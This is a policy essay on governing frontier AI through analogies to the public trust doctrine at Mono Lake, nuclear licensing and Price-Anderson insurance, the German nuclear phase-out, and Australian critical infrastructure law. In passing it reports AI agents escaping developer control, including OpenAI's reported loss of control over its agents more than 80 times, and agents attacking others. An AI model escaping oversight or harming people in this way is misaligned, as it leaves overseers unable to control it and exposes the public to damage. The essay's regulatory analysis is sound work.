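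The best-known answer to the objection came from Joseph Sax, a law professor whose 1970 article *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* revived the doctrine. Sax described three restrictions that people commonly thought it placed on governments. They had to use trust property for a public purpose and keep it open to the public, they could not sell it even at a fair price, and they had to preserve it for particular kinds of use. He was more interested in why courts kept returning to the doctrine. In a passage that Huq quotes, he called the public trust "a name courts give to their concerns about the insufficiencies of the democratic process". A lake is worth a little to each of several million people and a great deal to one company, so the company lobbies harder. Sax wanted judges to notice when such lobbying had shaped a decision and send it back for open debate. The same imbalance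 exists between a few AI companies and the billions of people who would each bear a small share of the risk.

### Mono Lake

According to Mono Basin Research's *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*, a Berkeley student named Tim Such, influenced by Sax's article, was the first to suggest using the doctrine to save Mono Lake, which was shrinking.

Mono Lake lies east of Yosemite National Park. It is too salty for fish, but its brine shrimp feed vast numbers of migrating birds. In 1940 California's water authority gave Los Angeles a permit to take virtually all the water from four of the five streams that flow into it. Local people protested. The authority agreed the loss of scenery was unfortunate but thought it had "no alternative", because a statute ranked domestic use as the highest use of water.

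The city took about 57,000 acre-feet a year until 1970 and nearly 100,000 a year in the following decade, after it built a second aqueduct. (An acre-foot of water covers an acre one foot deep.) The State Water Board's *Mono Lake Basin* puts the lake's total fall between 1941 and 1982 at 45 feet. By 1979 the lake had lost more than a quarter of its area, and coyotes could walk to an island where California gulls nested. Two years later 95% of the gull chicks that hatched at the lake died before maturity, though the city blamed heat and human activity, among other causes.

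The National Audubon Society and the Mono Lake Committee, a local campaign group, sued in 1979. A lower court ruled that California's water permit system left no separate role for the public trust. The Supreme Court of California (1983) disagreed in *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court*, holding that the state has a continuing power to supervise its navigable waters. Nobody can therefore acquire a vested right (one the state cannot later cut back) to divert water in a way that harms those waters. Boats could not use the four streams, but the court extended the protection to them because draining them damaged a lake that boats could use.

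Under the doctrine, the state is the trustee, Mono Lake is the trust property, and the public is the beneficiary. Los Angeles held a limited right to use water for as long as the state, having weighed the public's interest, continued to allow it. The city is itself a public body, but the court applied the rule to "any other party" too. A holder may keep what it has built, and a buyer of tidelands keeps title to the soil, but neither can use those rights to stop the state from protecting the trust. The court also rejected the idea that the state must generally pay compensation for doing so.

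In California, any member of the public can sue over harm to the trust, which avoids much of the trouble over standing that donors and private nuisance plaintiffs face. Federal courts are stricter about standing. In 2020 one of them refused to decide a public trust claim against the Obama presidential library in Chicago because the residents who brought it lacked standing.

The court softened the rule for flowing water. Much of California would be uninhabitable without water from somewhere else, so the state may approve a diversion even if it harms a lake. But it must first consider the harm and avoid or minimize it "so far as feasible". Nobody had done so in 1940, and the court called for a proper study of the city's rights without ordering any cut in its supply. Heydinger, an early commentator, saw the feasibility qualification as one difficulty in applying the doctrine. An agency that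 wants to approve something can usually find reasons to call the alternatives infeasible.

### What Los Angeles gave up, and how slowly

The 1983 ruling itself returned no water to the lake. California Water Boards' *Mono Lake Modeling* (2026), a presentation by state officials, recounts that a county court halted the diversions in 1989. In 1994, after 43 days of hearings, the State Water Board amended the city's licences. It set a target lake level of 6,392 feet above sea level, 17 feet higher than the level at the time, and expected the lake to reach it by 2014.

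Until the lake reaches 6,391 feet, the amount the city may take depends on the level:

| Lake level | Yearly limit on diversions |
|---|---|
| Below 6,377 feet | None allowed |
| 6,377 to 6,380 feet | 4,500 acre-feet |
| 6,380 to 6,391 feet | 16,000 acre-feet |

Even the highest of these limits is 84% below what the city took on average in the 1970s, and the city must also leave enough water in the streams for fish.

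The lake has recovered about half of the required 17 feet. In March 2026 it was about 9 feet below the target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mono Lake water levels are well below what's required* (2026). Hindustan Times' *In 1994, California ordered Los Angeles to curb its Mono Lake diversions* (2026) reported in October that the lake had still not reached the target.

Climate scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, working for the board, estimate that the lake would be about 4 feet higher without the city's diversions and about 2.6 feet higher without climate change. They think ending the diversions would roughly double the chance of reaching the target within 20 years. The city's water department replies that rain, evaporation and runoff matter more, and that independent experts have not reviewed the model. The scientists' own figures partly support the department,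 since the diversions account for less than half of the shortfall. But the diversions are the part the city can stop, and the city gets only about 2% of its water from the Mono Basin.

The two sides also disagree about how much harm the delay is doing. California Policy Center's *The Economics of Managing Mono Lake*, a think-tank commentary, describes the acute crisis as over and cites a model by the city's water department that predicts the lake will reach its target in 22 to 26 years. In *State Water Board Mono Lake Public Workshop 1*, the Mono Lake Committee, which has campaigned for the lake since the 1970s, reports measurable strain on the shrimp and flies that the birds eat.

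Part of the delay comes from how the board wrote its order. The 16,000 acre-foot limit applies across an 11-foot range of lake levels, so it does not tighten if the lake stops rising. The only consequence of missing the 2014 deadline was another board hearing. The Mono Lake Committee expected that hearing in 2025 (*The Mono Lake Decision turns 30*), but in June 2026 the board was still holding workshops to gather information. Ruth Galanter, a former Los Angeles councillor who helped broker the agreement behind the 1994 decision, told the board that "this kind of delay is what gives regulation a bad name".

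The board's idea of tying the holder's allowance to a measured danger could also apply to AI. A regulator might let a laboratory run its most capable models more freely as its containment tests improved. But the regulator would need to tighten the limits automatically when a deadline passed. It would also have to avoid delays on this scale, because a laboratory cannot take back weights it has published, whereas a lake can refill once the water returns.

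### A public trust in data

Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, proposes extending the doctrine to personal data. A city or state would pass a law making itself the legal owner of its residents' data, for the benefit of the public. Companies would still store the data, so that officials could not freely read it, but the companies would have to follow the trust's rules for using it. He would start with location data from apps, vehicles and sensors, and perhaps later add data from social networks and online shops.

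The trust could charge companies a share of their profits and spend the money on the residents. It could forbid some uses, such as training facial recognition systems on people's photographs. It could also require companies to do useful work in return for access, such as having a ride-hailing company help reduce traffic. A state official would act as trustee and could demand an account of how a company had used the data, recover data from anyone misusing it and seek fines. In extreme cases the trustee could ask a court to dissolve the company. Huq would also let private citizens ask a court to review a licence the government had granted.

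Parts of this already exist. Barcelona has required companies such as bike-sharing firms to hand over the data they collect, and New York requires ride-hailing companies to report the time and place of every pickup. But New York does not own the data, and Huq thinks ownership would let a city attach more conditions to its use.

The case for treating data this way is that no single person or company creates its value alone. Data on one person's movements is worth almost nothing to a company, while data on a million people's movements is worth a lot. Pope Leo's claim that data and algorithms belong among the goods meant for everyone has a similar basis. Huq adds a legal argument based on a 1991 US Supreme Court ruling that copyright does not cover bare facts, such as the names and numbers in a telephone directory. If nobody owns the data, he argues, nobody can object that the state has taken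 their property.

Courts might enforce such a trust only weakly. According to Huq, Illinois judges closely examine any gift of land that was once under water, but where a statute created the trust, they ask only whether the legislature's authorization was broad enough. Other states, including Hawaii and California, examine decisions about trust property more closely. The law creating a data trust would have to specify the stricter review, or a later city council could easily give the data away.

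### From data to AI models

Huq's proposal covers data, the raw material of AI, more than AI itself. No well-known work applies the doctrine in detail to model weights or chips, so the comparison has to extend Huq's. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025), a policy paper from a German foundation, addresses a related worry, that a few companies dominate the leading models, computing power and data, but it proposes building public alternatives.

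| Role | Mono Lake | Huq's data trust | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | California | A city or state | Whichever government passes the law |
| Trust property | The lake | Residents' personal data | Weights, chips or training data |
| Beneficiary | The people of California | The residents | Humanity, if the duty is to match its purpose |
| Holder of a limited right | Los Angeles | Companies that store and use the data | The laboratory and anyone with a copy |
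| Source of the state's title | Statehood in 1850 | A new law | None so far |

The most obvious difference between AI models and lakes is that people make models. Huq, answering the same objection about data, argues that the Chicago lake bed also owed its value to what people had built around it. The use of other people's writing in training also supports extending the doctrine, but much more to training data than to weights. Unlike the lake bed, which would have been there without the railroad, GPT-5.6 Sol would not exist without OpenAI. A company may also stop building models if it expects the state to claim them, whereas a river keeps flowing after the state claims it.

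The state has also never held these models. In the Chicago and Mono Lake cases, the holder had received its rights from the state, which could not give away more than it had. That reasoning doesn't work for a laboratory that built its model with private money. A legislature could create the trust by statute, as Huq proposes for data, but it would probably be taking something from the laboratory. Weights are usually trade secrets, which American law can treat as property. Musser (2026) warns in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that even forcing developers to disclose trade secrets to the public could violate the Constitution.

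A more cautious government could attach a trust to things it already holds that AI companies want, such as public land for data centres or public records for training. If a data centre in California applied to draw cooling water from a stream that feeds a navigable river, the state would already have to apply the Mono Lake rule, but only to protect the river.

Another objection is that the doctrine primarily binds the state. Field used it to restrain a legislature, and the Mono Lake court used it to tell the state to reconsider its own permits. If the state did nothing, an AI company could endanger the public for years without breaching any trust. The best reply is that a duty on the state can be useful in itself. Most proposals for AI assume that a government will protect the public from companies, but a government could sell its control to a company or want a dangerous model for its own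 purposes. The public trust is one of the few old doctrines that deals with that problem.

**Access and safety.** The doctrine traditionally protected access, so that anyone could sail, trade or fish. Applied to model weights, a right of access might mean publishing them, which could be the most dangerous option. Defenders of extending the doctrine to AI can cite Marks v. Whitney (1971), in which California's highest court held that leaving tidelands in their natural state is also a public use. The Mono Lake plaintiffs likewise wanted the water left where it was. The purpose of a trust can therefore shift towards protection. But California law lets the state choose between trust uses, so a government that chose wide access over safety would not necessarily breach the trust.

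A trust simply for "the benefit of humanity" would be even weaker. In the Mono Lake case, California's attorney general argued that the trust should cover every public use. The court rejected this argument because a trust that allowed anything of public benefit would place practically no limit on the state. The court required uses to be connected with the particular lake or shore. A trust over AI would need a similarly specific purpose, such as keeping a model's weights secure.

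The beneficiaries are also limited to the people of one state. Wilson's phalaropes migrate between Mono Lake and Argentina, but Argentines who enjoy the birds were not beneficiaries of the trust. An escaped AI agent can cross borders more easily than these birds, so a similar trust for AI could exclude people whom the agent harms.

An older California case that the Mono Lake court relied on may be a better guide. In the 1880s the Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company and other operators used water cannon to wash gold out of hillsides and dumped 600,000 cubic yards of sand and gravel a year into a fork of the American River. The debris raised riverbeds downstream, blocked boats and threatened nearby land with floods. In 1884 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the dumping, although it recognized that this might end California's gold mining industry.

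The river belonged to the public, and that was enough to restrict how a private company used its own equipment, without any claim that the cannon or the gold was public too. An AI model resembles the cannon more than the river. On this view, a legislature could leave title to the weights with the laboratory and declare a public trust over something the model might damage, such as the networks that hospitals and water utilities depend on. This would define the public right that Bonta currently has to argue for. The result would be close to a nuisance claim, but with a firmer basis and, in California, many more people entitled to sue.

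### The atmosphere

Climate campaigners have already tried to extend the doctrine to the atmosphere, which no state had ever owned or granted. In 2012 a federal court in Washington, DC, rejected their argument in Alec L. v. Jackson because it considered the doctrine a matter of state law that did not bind the federal government.

Juliana v. United States went further. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels, relying on both the public trust and the constitutional guarantee of due process. A judge let both claims proceed the following year. She said she did not need to decide whether the atmosphere was trust property, since the plaintiffs also alleged harm to the sea near the coast, which fits the doctrine more easily. In 2020 an appeal court ruled, by two votes to one, that the plaintiffs lacked standing because judges could not design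 and supervise a national plan to reduce emissions. It ordered the case dismissed in 2024. The litigation ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, before any higher court had decided whether the trust covers the air.

Campaigners have done better with constitutional texts. In Held v. Montana, sixteen young people challenged a state law that stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects. Montana's Supreme Court struck the law down in December 2024, relying on the state constitution's guarantee of a "clean and healthful environment", not on the public trust doctrine.

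Since 1971, Pennsylvania's constitution has made the state trustee of public natural resources for all its people, including future generations. In 2013, in a case about gas drilling, the leading opinion in the state's highest court counted the air among those resources. Voters had already named the trustee and the beneficiaries in the constitution, so the judges did not have to extend a doctrine about harbours to cover air.

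A legislature could write a similar clause for AI, and including future generations would bring it closer to a duty to humanity. But in the Montana and Mono Lake cases, the courts mainly required officials to consider harm before granting approval. Courts would have no comparable state decision to review for most AI models, because American states do not require a company to get a permit to train one.

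## Nuclear power plants: ownership as a licensed privilege

Nobody in the United States may own a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees civilian nuclear power. An accident at one plant could ruin a region, so Congress banned private ownership and then allowed it only for companies that meet certain conditions.

### From licence to shutdown

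The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to acquire, possess or use a reactor without a licence. Because the ban covers ownership as well as operation, separating the two does not avoid it. A utility that owns a tenth of a plant and lets a partner run it must still be named on the licence.

Congress also restricted who can own a plant. Section 103d of the Act, reproduced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination (FOCD) of Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, bars the agency from licensing any company it has reason to believe is "owned, controlled, or dominated" by a foreign person, company or government. According to K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026), the rule ended a plan for more reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner pulled out and left the French company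 EDF as the only applicant.

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 loosened this rule. *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that owners from India and 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, can now get a reactor licence. Turkey is also an OECD member but is excluded because one of its defence agencies was under American sanctions. The NRC's new rule took effect on 7 July 2026. Chinese and Russian owners still cannot qualify, and the NRC must still refuse anyone whose licence would endanger national security or public health and safety. Congress therefore relaxed the nationality test but kept the danger test. Putting danger ahead of nationality seems right for AI too, although a nationality rule is much easier to apply.

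Owners also need permission to sell. Section 184 of the Act requires the NRC's written consent before a licence passes to someone else, even indirectly through a change of control. A merger between two parent companies can need approval even if the licensed subsidiary stays the same. A bank can hold a mortgage on a plant, but it cannot take possession without meeting the same requirements as any other licence holder. No American safety regulator would have to approve a fund's purchase of an AI laboratory, or a creditor's seizure of its models in bankruptcy.

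The owner must also show that it will have the money to dismantle the plant and clean up the site. The NRC sets a minimum based on the type and size of the reactor. Owners usually build up the sum in a trust fund outside their control, and they report on it at least every two years. The rule exists because a closed plant earns nothing but remains dangerous. A bankrupt AI laboratory would pose a similar problem, since somebody would still have to guard its weights, or destroy them and prove it.

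Finally, the NRC stations inspectors at the plants and can order an owner to stop operating. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. No accident had occurred, but the plant stayed closed for about two years. When OpenAI's staff restarted their tests in 2026 after a partial repair, no official could have ordered them to stop without first going to court.

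### Who pays for an accident

Utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on whether insurers could help regulate frontier AI. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires owners to carry insurance, makes them share the cost of a large accident, and caps what they can owe for it. The plant's insurance pays victims regardless of who was at fault, so a family living nearby does not have to find out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve caused the accident.

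The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* states that, as of July 2025, each site must have $500 million of private insurance, for which owners pay an average of about $1.5 million a year. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every owner in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, even if its own plants have run perfectly. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, they could raise about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% could add as much as roughly $7.9 million per reactor.

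Suppose an accident at a single-reactor plant does $100 billion of damage to the surrounding region. The figure is invented, but the payments follow the actual rules.

| Part of the damage | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | $0.50 billion | The insurers |
| Retrospective premiums | $15.01 billion | Owners of all 95 reactors, $158 million for each |
| Surcharge | $0.75 billion | The same owners, $7.9 million for each reactor |
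| Everything above the cap | $83.74 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts |

The owner of the failed reactor would pay the victims about $166 million, less than 0.2% of the damage. It would also lose its plant and have to clean up the site, for which the NRC requires another $1.06 billion of insurance. The other owners would pay about $15.6 billion between them.

People who had lost their homes, health or livelihoods would bear the remaining $84 billion themselves. Their own insurance would not cover it, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Congress has committed itself to consider further relief, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) points out that the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Congress could charge the industry, use general taxes or pay only part of the sum. Even the money below the cap could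 arrive slowly, because the Act limits what an owner must pay each year. In 2018 the limit was $19 million per reactor, or about $1.9 billion for the whole industry.

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy. An owner liable for the full $100 billion would need far more insurance, which might not be available, and its electricity would cost more. Under the cap, people who live near reactors bear that risk without being paid for it.

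Defenders argue that victims accept the cap in exchange for assured compensation. Without the scheme, victims could claim the full amount from one company, but it would probably go bankrupt, whereas the scheme assures them of $16 billion from the entire industry. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap, then only $560 million, in Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978). The court relied partly on Congress's promise to act if an accident caused more damage than the cap covered.

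The best evidence for the defenders is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and at the adjusters' request, families returned several thousand dollars they had not spent. The insurers also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By 2003 they had spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, roughly half of the site insurance available at the time of the accident. The scheme worked well, but the accident was too small to require the retrospective premiums. The defenders seem to have the better argument for damage up to about $16 billion, but above that amount victims have only a political promise.

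In 1966, Congress amended the 1957 Act to impose something close to strict liability on reactor operators, but only for accidents that the NRC declares to be "extraordinary". The NRC did not declare Three Mile Island to be one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI liability, oversimplifies this history when it credits the 1957 Act with imposing strict liability on operators.

The shared payments also give each owner a reason to worry about how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and grades them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers also make a considerable effort to price the risk of each site, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. An insurer that pays at most $500 million has little financial reason to care whether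 an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so guarding against the largest losses falls to the NRC.

### What Germany could take without paying

American owners know most of these conditions before they build. In Germany, parliament decided to close plants that the state had already licensed, and the owners challenged the decision in the Federal Constitutional Court. Their case is the best test of how far lawmakers can restrict ownership under a constitution that says property entails obligations.

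A 2002 law gave each German nuclear plant an allowance of electricity that it could still produce before closing. The law set no final date and let owners transfer unused allowances to newer plants. In December 2010 a new government increased the allowances enough to keep the plants running for another twelve years on average. Three months later an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. By August 2011 parliament had cancelled the increase and set a closing date for every plant. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, complained that this violated their property rights.

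The state won on most points. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) that an expropriation, for which the state must always pay, happens only when the state takes property for itself or for someone else. Parliament wanted the reactors closed but did not want to own them. A ban on using property is therefore not an expropriation, even if it destroys nearly all the property's value.

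The judges also held that a nuclear licence is not property. It lifts a ban on a dangerous activity. Its holder cannot freely sell it and did not earn it through its own work or investment. The plants themselves are property, but with a "particularly strong social dimension", because they supply the population with energy and can do extreme harm. This gave parliament more freedom to regulate them than it would have with a family's house.

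Parliament could therefore cancel the whole 2010 extension without paying for the lost electricity, although the extension was nearly twice as large as what remained of the 2002 allowances. Lawmakers had granted the extra years as a political decision in the companies' favour, and the companies had given nothing in return. Parliament also didn't need new evidence of danger. Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors, but the judges accepted that elected lawmakers may respond when the public becomes less willing to live with a known risk. A similar rule would help lawmakers dealing with AI, since experts disagree widely about its dangers.

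The state did owe the companies something in two situations. First, RWE and Vattenfall could not use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates. Parliament had granted those allowances to make up for the original decision to end nuclear power, and had encouraged owners to rely on them. The court noted in its summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), that parliament could have avoided the problem by staggering the closing dates differently. Second, the state had to provide for companies that had invested in their plants between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, because the extension had encouraged those investments.

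Parliament passed an amending law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that it had not met the court's requirements. The government settled in March 2021 for €2.428 billion, according to ANSA's *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear* (2021). World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

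In 2016, Clean Energy Wire, citing a German newspaper, put the companies' claims at about €19 billion, so they received roughly an eighth of what they had reportedly sought. In the settlement, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including an international arbitration that Vattenfall had brought under the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment treaty (Nuclear Engineering International). A state that closes a foreign-owned AI laboratory might face similar claims even if its own constitution allows the closure.

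On this reasoning, a German law ordering a company to delete a dangerous model would probably not be an expropriation, as long as the state did not keep a copy. The state might still owe compensation, depending partly on how far the owner was responsible for the danger, which the judges said was particularly important. A company whose AI agents had already attacked someone would therefore have a weak claim.

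Timing would matter as well. The judges explained that if the law already regulates the use of property when the property is created, the constitution generally protects only the uses the law allows. AI companies are building their models before any licensing system exists, so a later ban would take away uses that had been lawful without a permit. A legislature that introduces licences early may therefore owe less compensation later. American lawmakers could not rely on any of this, because the US Constitution protects property without mentioning owners' obligations.

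### Reactors and models

A regulator can keep track of the 94 reactors operating in the United States because they stay in place and cannot be copied as model weights can. If the NRC suspends a plant's licence, the danger from its operation largely stops, although its used fuel still needs guarding. Licensing AI laboratories could work similarly while they keep their weights secret, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. But suspending a laboratory's licence would achieve little once its weights were public. Licensing data centres would also do little to control a finished model, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. The laboratory's licence would therefore have to require it to keep its weights secure from the start.

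Nuclear accidents are also easier to recognize than AI accidents. The NRC and the insurers know roughly what to expect, which is a release of radiation from a known place. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* anticipates disputes over what would count as an "AI incident" and how much cover different incidents should have. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and it is unclear how many of those cases an insurer would have called accidents. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, observes that American nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, and that AI has no comparable scale. The proposal would have federal agencies publish one within six months. This deadline seems optimistic, since the agencies would have to agree on how to measure dangers that nobody has yet seen.

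*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) nevertheless calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it compares. It reports the objection that nuclear weapons differ from AI because they are centrally controlled, face clear physical limits and cause catastrophes at a definite moment. The paper replies that its comparison is with civilian power stations, but this does little to answer the objection because power stations share most of those features.

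Reactors in the United States also have a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while frontier AI has none. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a body of about five members, modeled partly on the NRC. He would like it to be independent of the president but doubts that the Supreme Court would allow that. He suggests that the president could instead publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

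The NRC's recent history suggests that licensing depends heavily on the regulator. An executive order has told the agency to license reactors faster, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell complained that the agency was losing "the very senior, most experienced folks". The NRC insists that it still reviews every application independently. An AI commission would probably find it even harder to keep experts, because the companies it regulated could pay them much more.

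### Proposals to license AI developers

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act comes closest to a licence to own AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework released on 1 October and not yet introduced as a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. They could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and would have a legal duty to identify and prevent "systemic risks and public harm".

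Jayapal modeled her framework on banking, but its effect would resemble nuclear licensing. Its main weakness is that it does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter. A vote in Congress also seems a poor test of safety, since members could refuse a charter for unrelated reasons.

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would license inspectors instead of developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new Commerce Department official would license independent organizations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

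Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government a weaker power to stop an AI model than the NRC has to shut down a reactor. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The NRC closed Peach Bottom because the plant's staff had fallen asleep. Under Anthropic's draft, similar carelessness at an AI laboratory would not be grounds for stopping a model unless the government could connect it to a risk of that size.

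Sceptics object that nobody knows how to apply such tests. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers checking models before companies use them to build their successors more practical than banning self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. An AI regulator would have to revise its tests for every new generation of models, whereas the NRC could draw on decades of experience with a fairly stable technology.

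Another objection is that licensing protects the companies that already have licences. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter by the commentator Amuse on X, warns that a new laboratory could run out of money while waiting for an assessor if only a few organizations qualify. The Frontier Act partly answers this concern. It would require continuous outside assessment only of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent development spending, and a federal watchdog would report every year on whether there were enough assessors.

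*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight. Government-authorized private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Like Price-Anderson, the proposal limits liability in exchange for oversight. But Price-Anderson gives victims of a nuclear accident a compensation fund in return for the limit, whereas under Ball's proposal victims of misuse would lose the defendant most able to pay them.

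### Proposals to pool the risk

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, had already argued for a scheme closer to Price-Anderson. Developers would bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that caused, or "easily could have caused", catastrophic losses, and would have to insure against that liability. Including near misses is a useful addition because it would give insurers a reason to study events like the attack on Hugging Face before a worse one happened.

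The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also borrows from Price-Anderson, but its examples include losses from medical software and self-driving cars. Those accidents happen often enough for ordinary insurers to learn to price the risk, so the nuclear model fits them less well. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare, in stages, a federal backstop for losses too large and closely linked for private insurers to absorb.

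A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If five companies had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $3 billion, about nineteen times what a nuclear owner owes for one reactor. The largest developers could perhaps afford that, but the company that caused the accident might be bankrupt. Developers also use similar methods, so one undiscovered flaw could cause accidents at several companies at once.

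*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes using catastrophe bonds to bring in money from outside the industry. Investors would earn interest on the money they lent, but lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happened. Whoever wrote the bond would still have to define the disaster, which ordinary insurers already struggle to do.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, objects that insurance and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which would be impossible after a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves describe. The piece therefore calls for licensing, testing before release and a power to halt development, along with liability and financial backing. Nuclear law supports that combination, since Congress never relied on the insurance pool alone. A $16 billion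 pool would be a poor safeguard without inspectors who could close a plant.

None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Democrats had just won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll had said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form any AI legislation would take and that the states might act first.

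## Australia's critical infrastructure law: duties on operators and on shareholders

Australia's law on ports, power grids and water supplies places continuing duties on both operators and larger investors, whereas American nuclear law relies on licences. It also lets the government take charge of an asset in an emergency. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018), the official text of the law as amended to June 2026, covers eleven sectors of the economy, including energy, banking, food and data storage. Within each sector, only the more important assets count as critical. A hospital qualifies if it has a general intensive care unit, and a water network if it serves at least 100,000 connections. The home affairs minister can add other assets, and can do so privately.

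### Who owes the duties

Most of the duties fall on the "responsible entity", which is usually the company that runs the asset or holds the licence to run it. For a public hospital, it is the local hospital network. The responsible entity therefore controls the asset, whether or not it also owns it.

The Act also imposes duties on each "direct interest holder". An investor qualifies in one of two ways:

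- together with its associates, it holds an interest of at least 10% in the asset;
- it holds an interest of any size that lets it influence or control the asset, directly or indirectly.

Influence includes having votes or a veto in the body that governs the asset, appointing that body's members or key staff, and affecting decisions about the business plan, major spending, contracts or loans. Associates include relatives, business partners and anyone acting in concert with the investor.

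This definition does not clearly cover shareholders, because the interest must be in the asset itself, and a shareholder normally owns part of a company rather than part of its power station. The rule on associates seems to bring shareholders in, because it treats a company as an associate of anyone with an interest in that company. Read literally, the rule might even cover someone with a single share, which Parliament can hardly have intended.

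Larger shareholders will appear in the government's records, because a direct interest holder must name everyone above it who can influence it. A 10% stake counts as influence at each step. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a company that owns 10% of another company, which has a 10% interest in a port. The fund's economic share of the port is only 0.1%, but the company with the direct interest must still report the fund's name to the government.

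A similar rule would suit AI companies, whose ownership is often complicated. The OpenAI Foundation would meet both tests, with 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake, so a test based only on stake size could miss it, but its power to elect a majority of the board would bring it into the records.

The Act exempts lenders, even after they have enforced their security. Under a similar law for AI, a bank that seized a bankrupt laboratory's models would not owe the investor's duties, though it would probably owe the operator's if it ran the models. Such an exemption seems a mistake for AI, since a bank that has just acquired a dangerous model may not know how to guard it.

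### What they must do

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give operating details for a register | Responsible entity | 30 days after a change | 50 units |
| Give ownership and control details for the register | Direct interest holder | 30 days after a change | 50 units |
| Report a cyber incident that materially disrupts essential goods or services | Responsible entity | 12 hours after learning of it | 50 units |
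| Report other cyber incidents that affect the asset | Responsible entity | 72 hours after learning of them | 50 units |
| Adopt and follow a risk management programme | Responsible entity | Continuous | 200 units |
| Submit a yearly report that the board has approved | Responsible entity | 90 days after the financial year ends | 150 units |

Ministerial rules decide which of these duties apply to which assets. A federal penalty unit was worth A$330 from November 2024, and a court can order a company to pay up to five times the number of units listed for a breach. A court could therefore order a company to pay up to about A$330,000 for having no risk management programme, or A$82,500 for reporting an attack late, which are small sums for a bank or an electricity network. Adjustments for inflation may have raised these figures slightly since.

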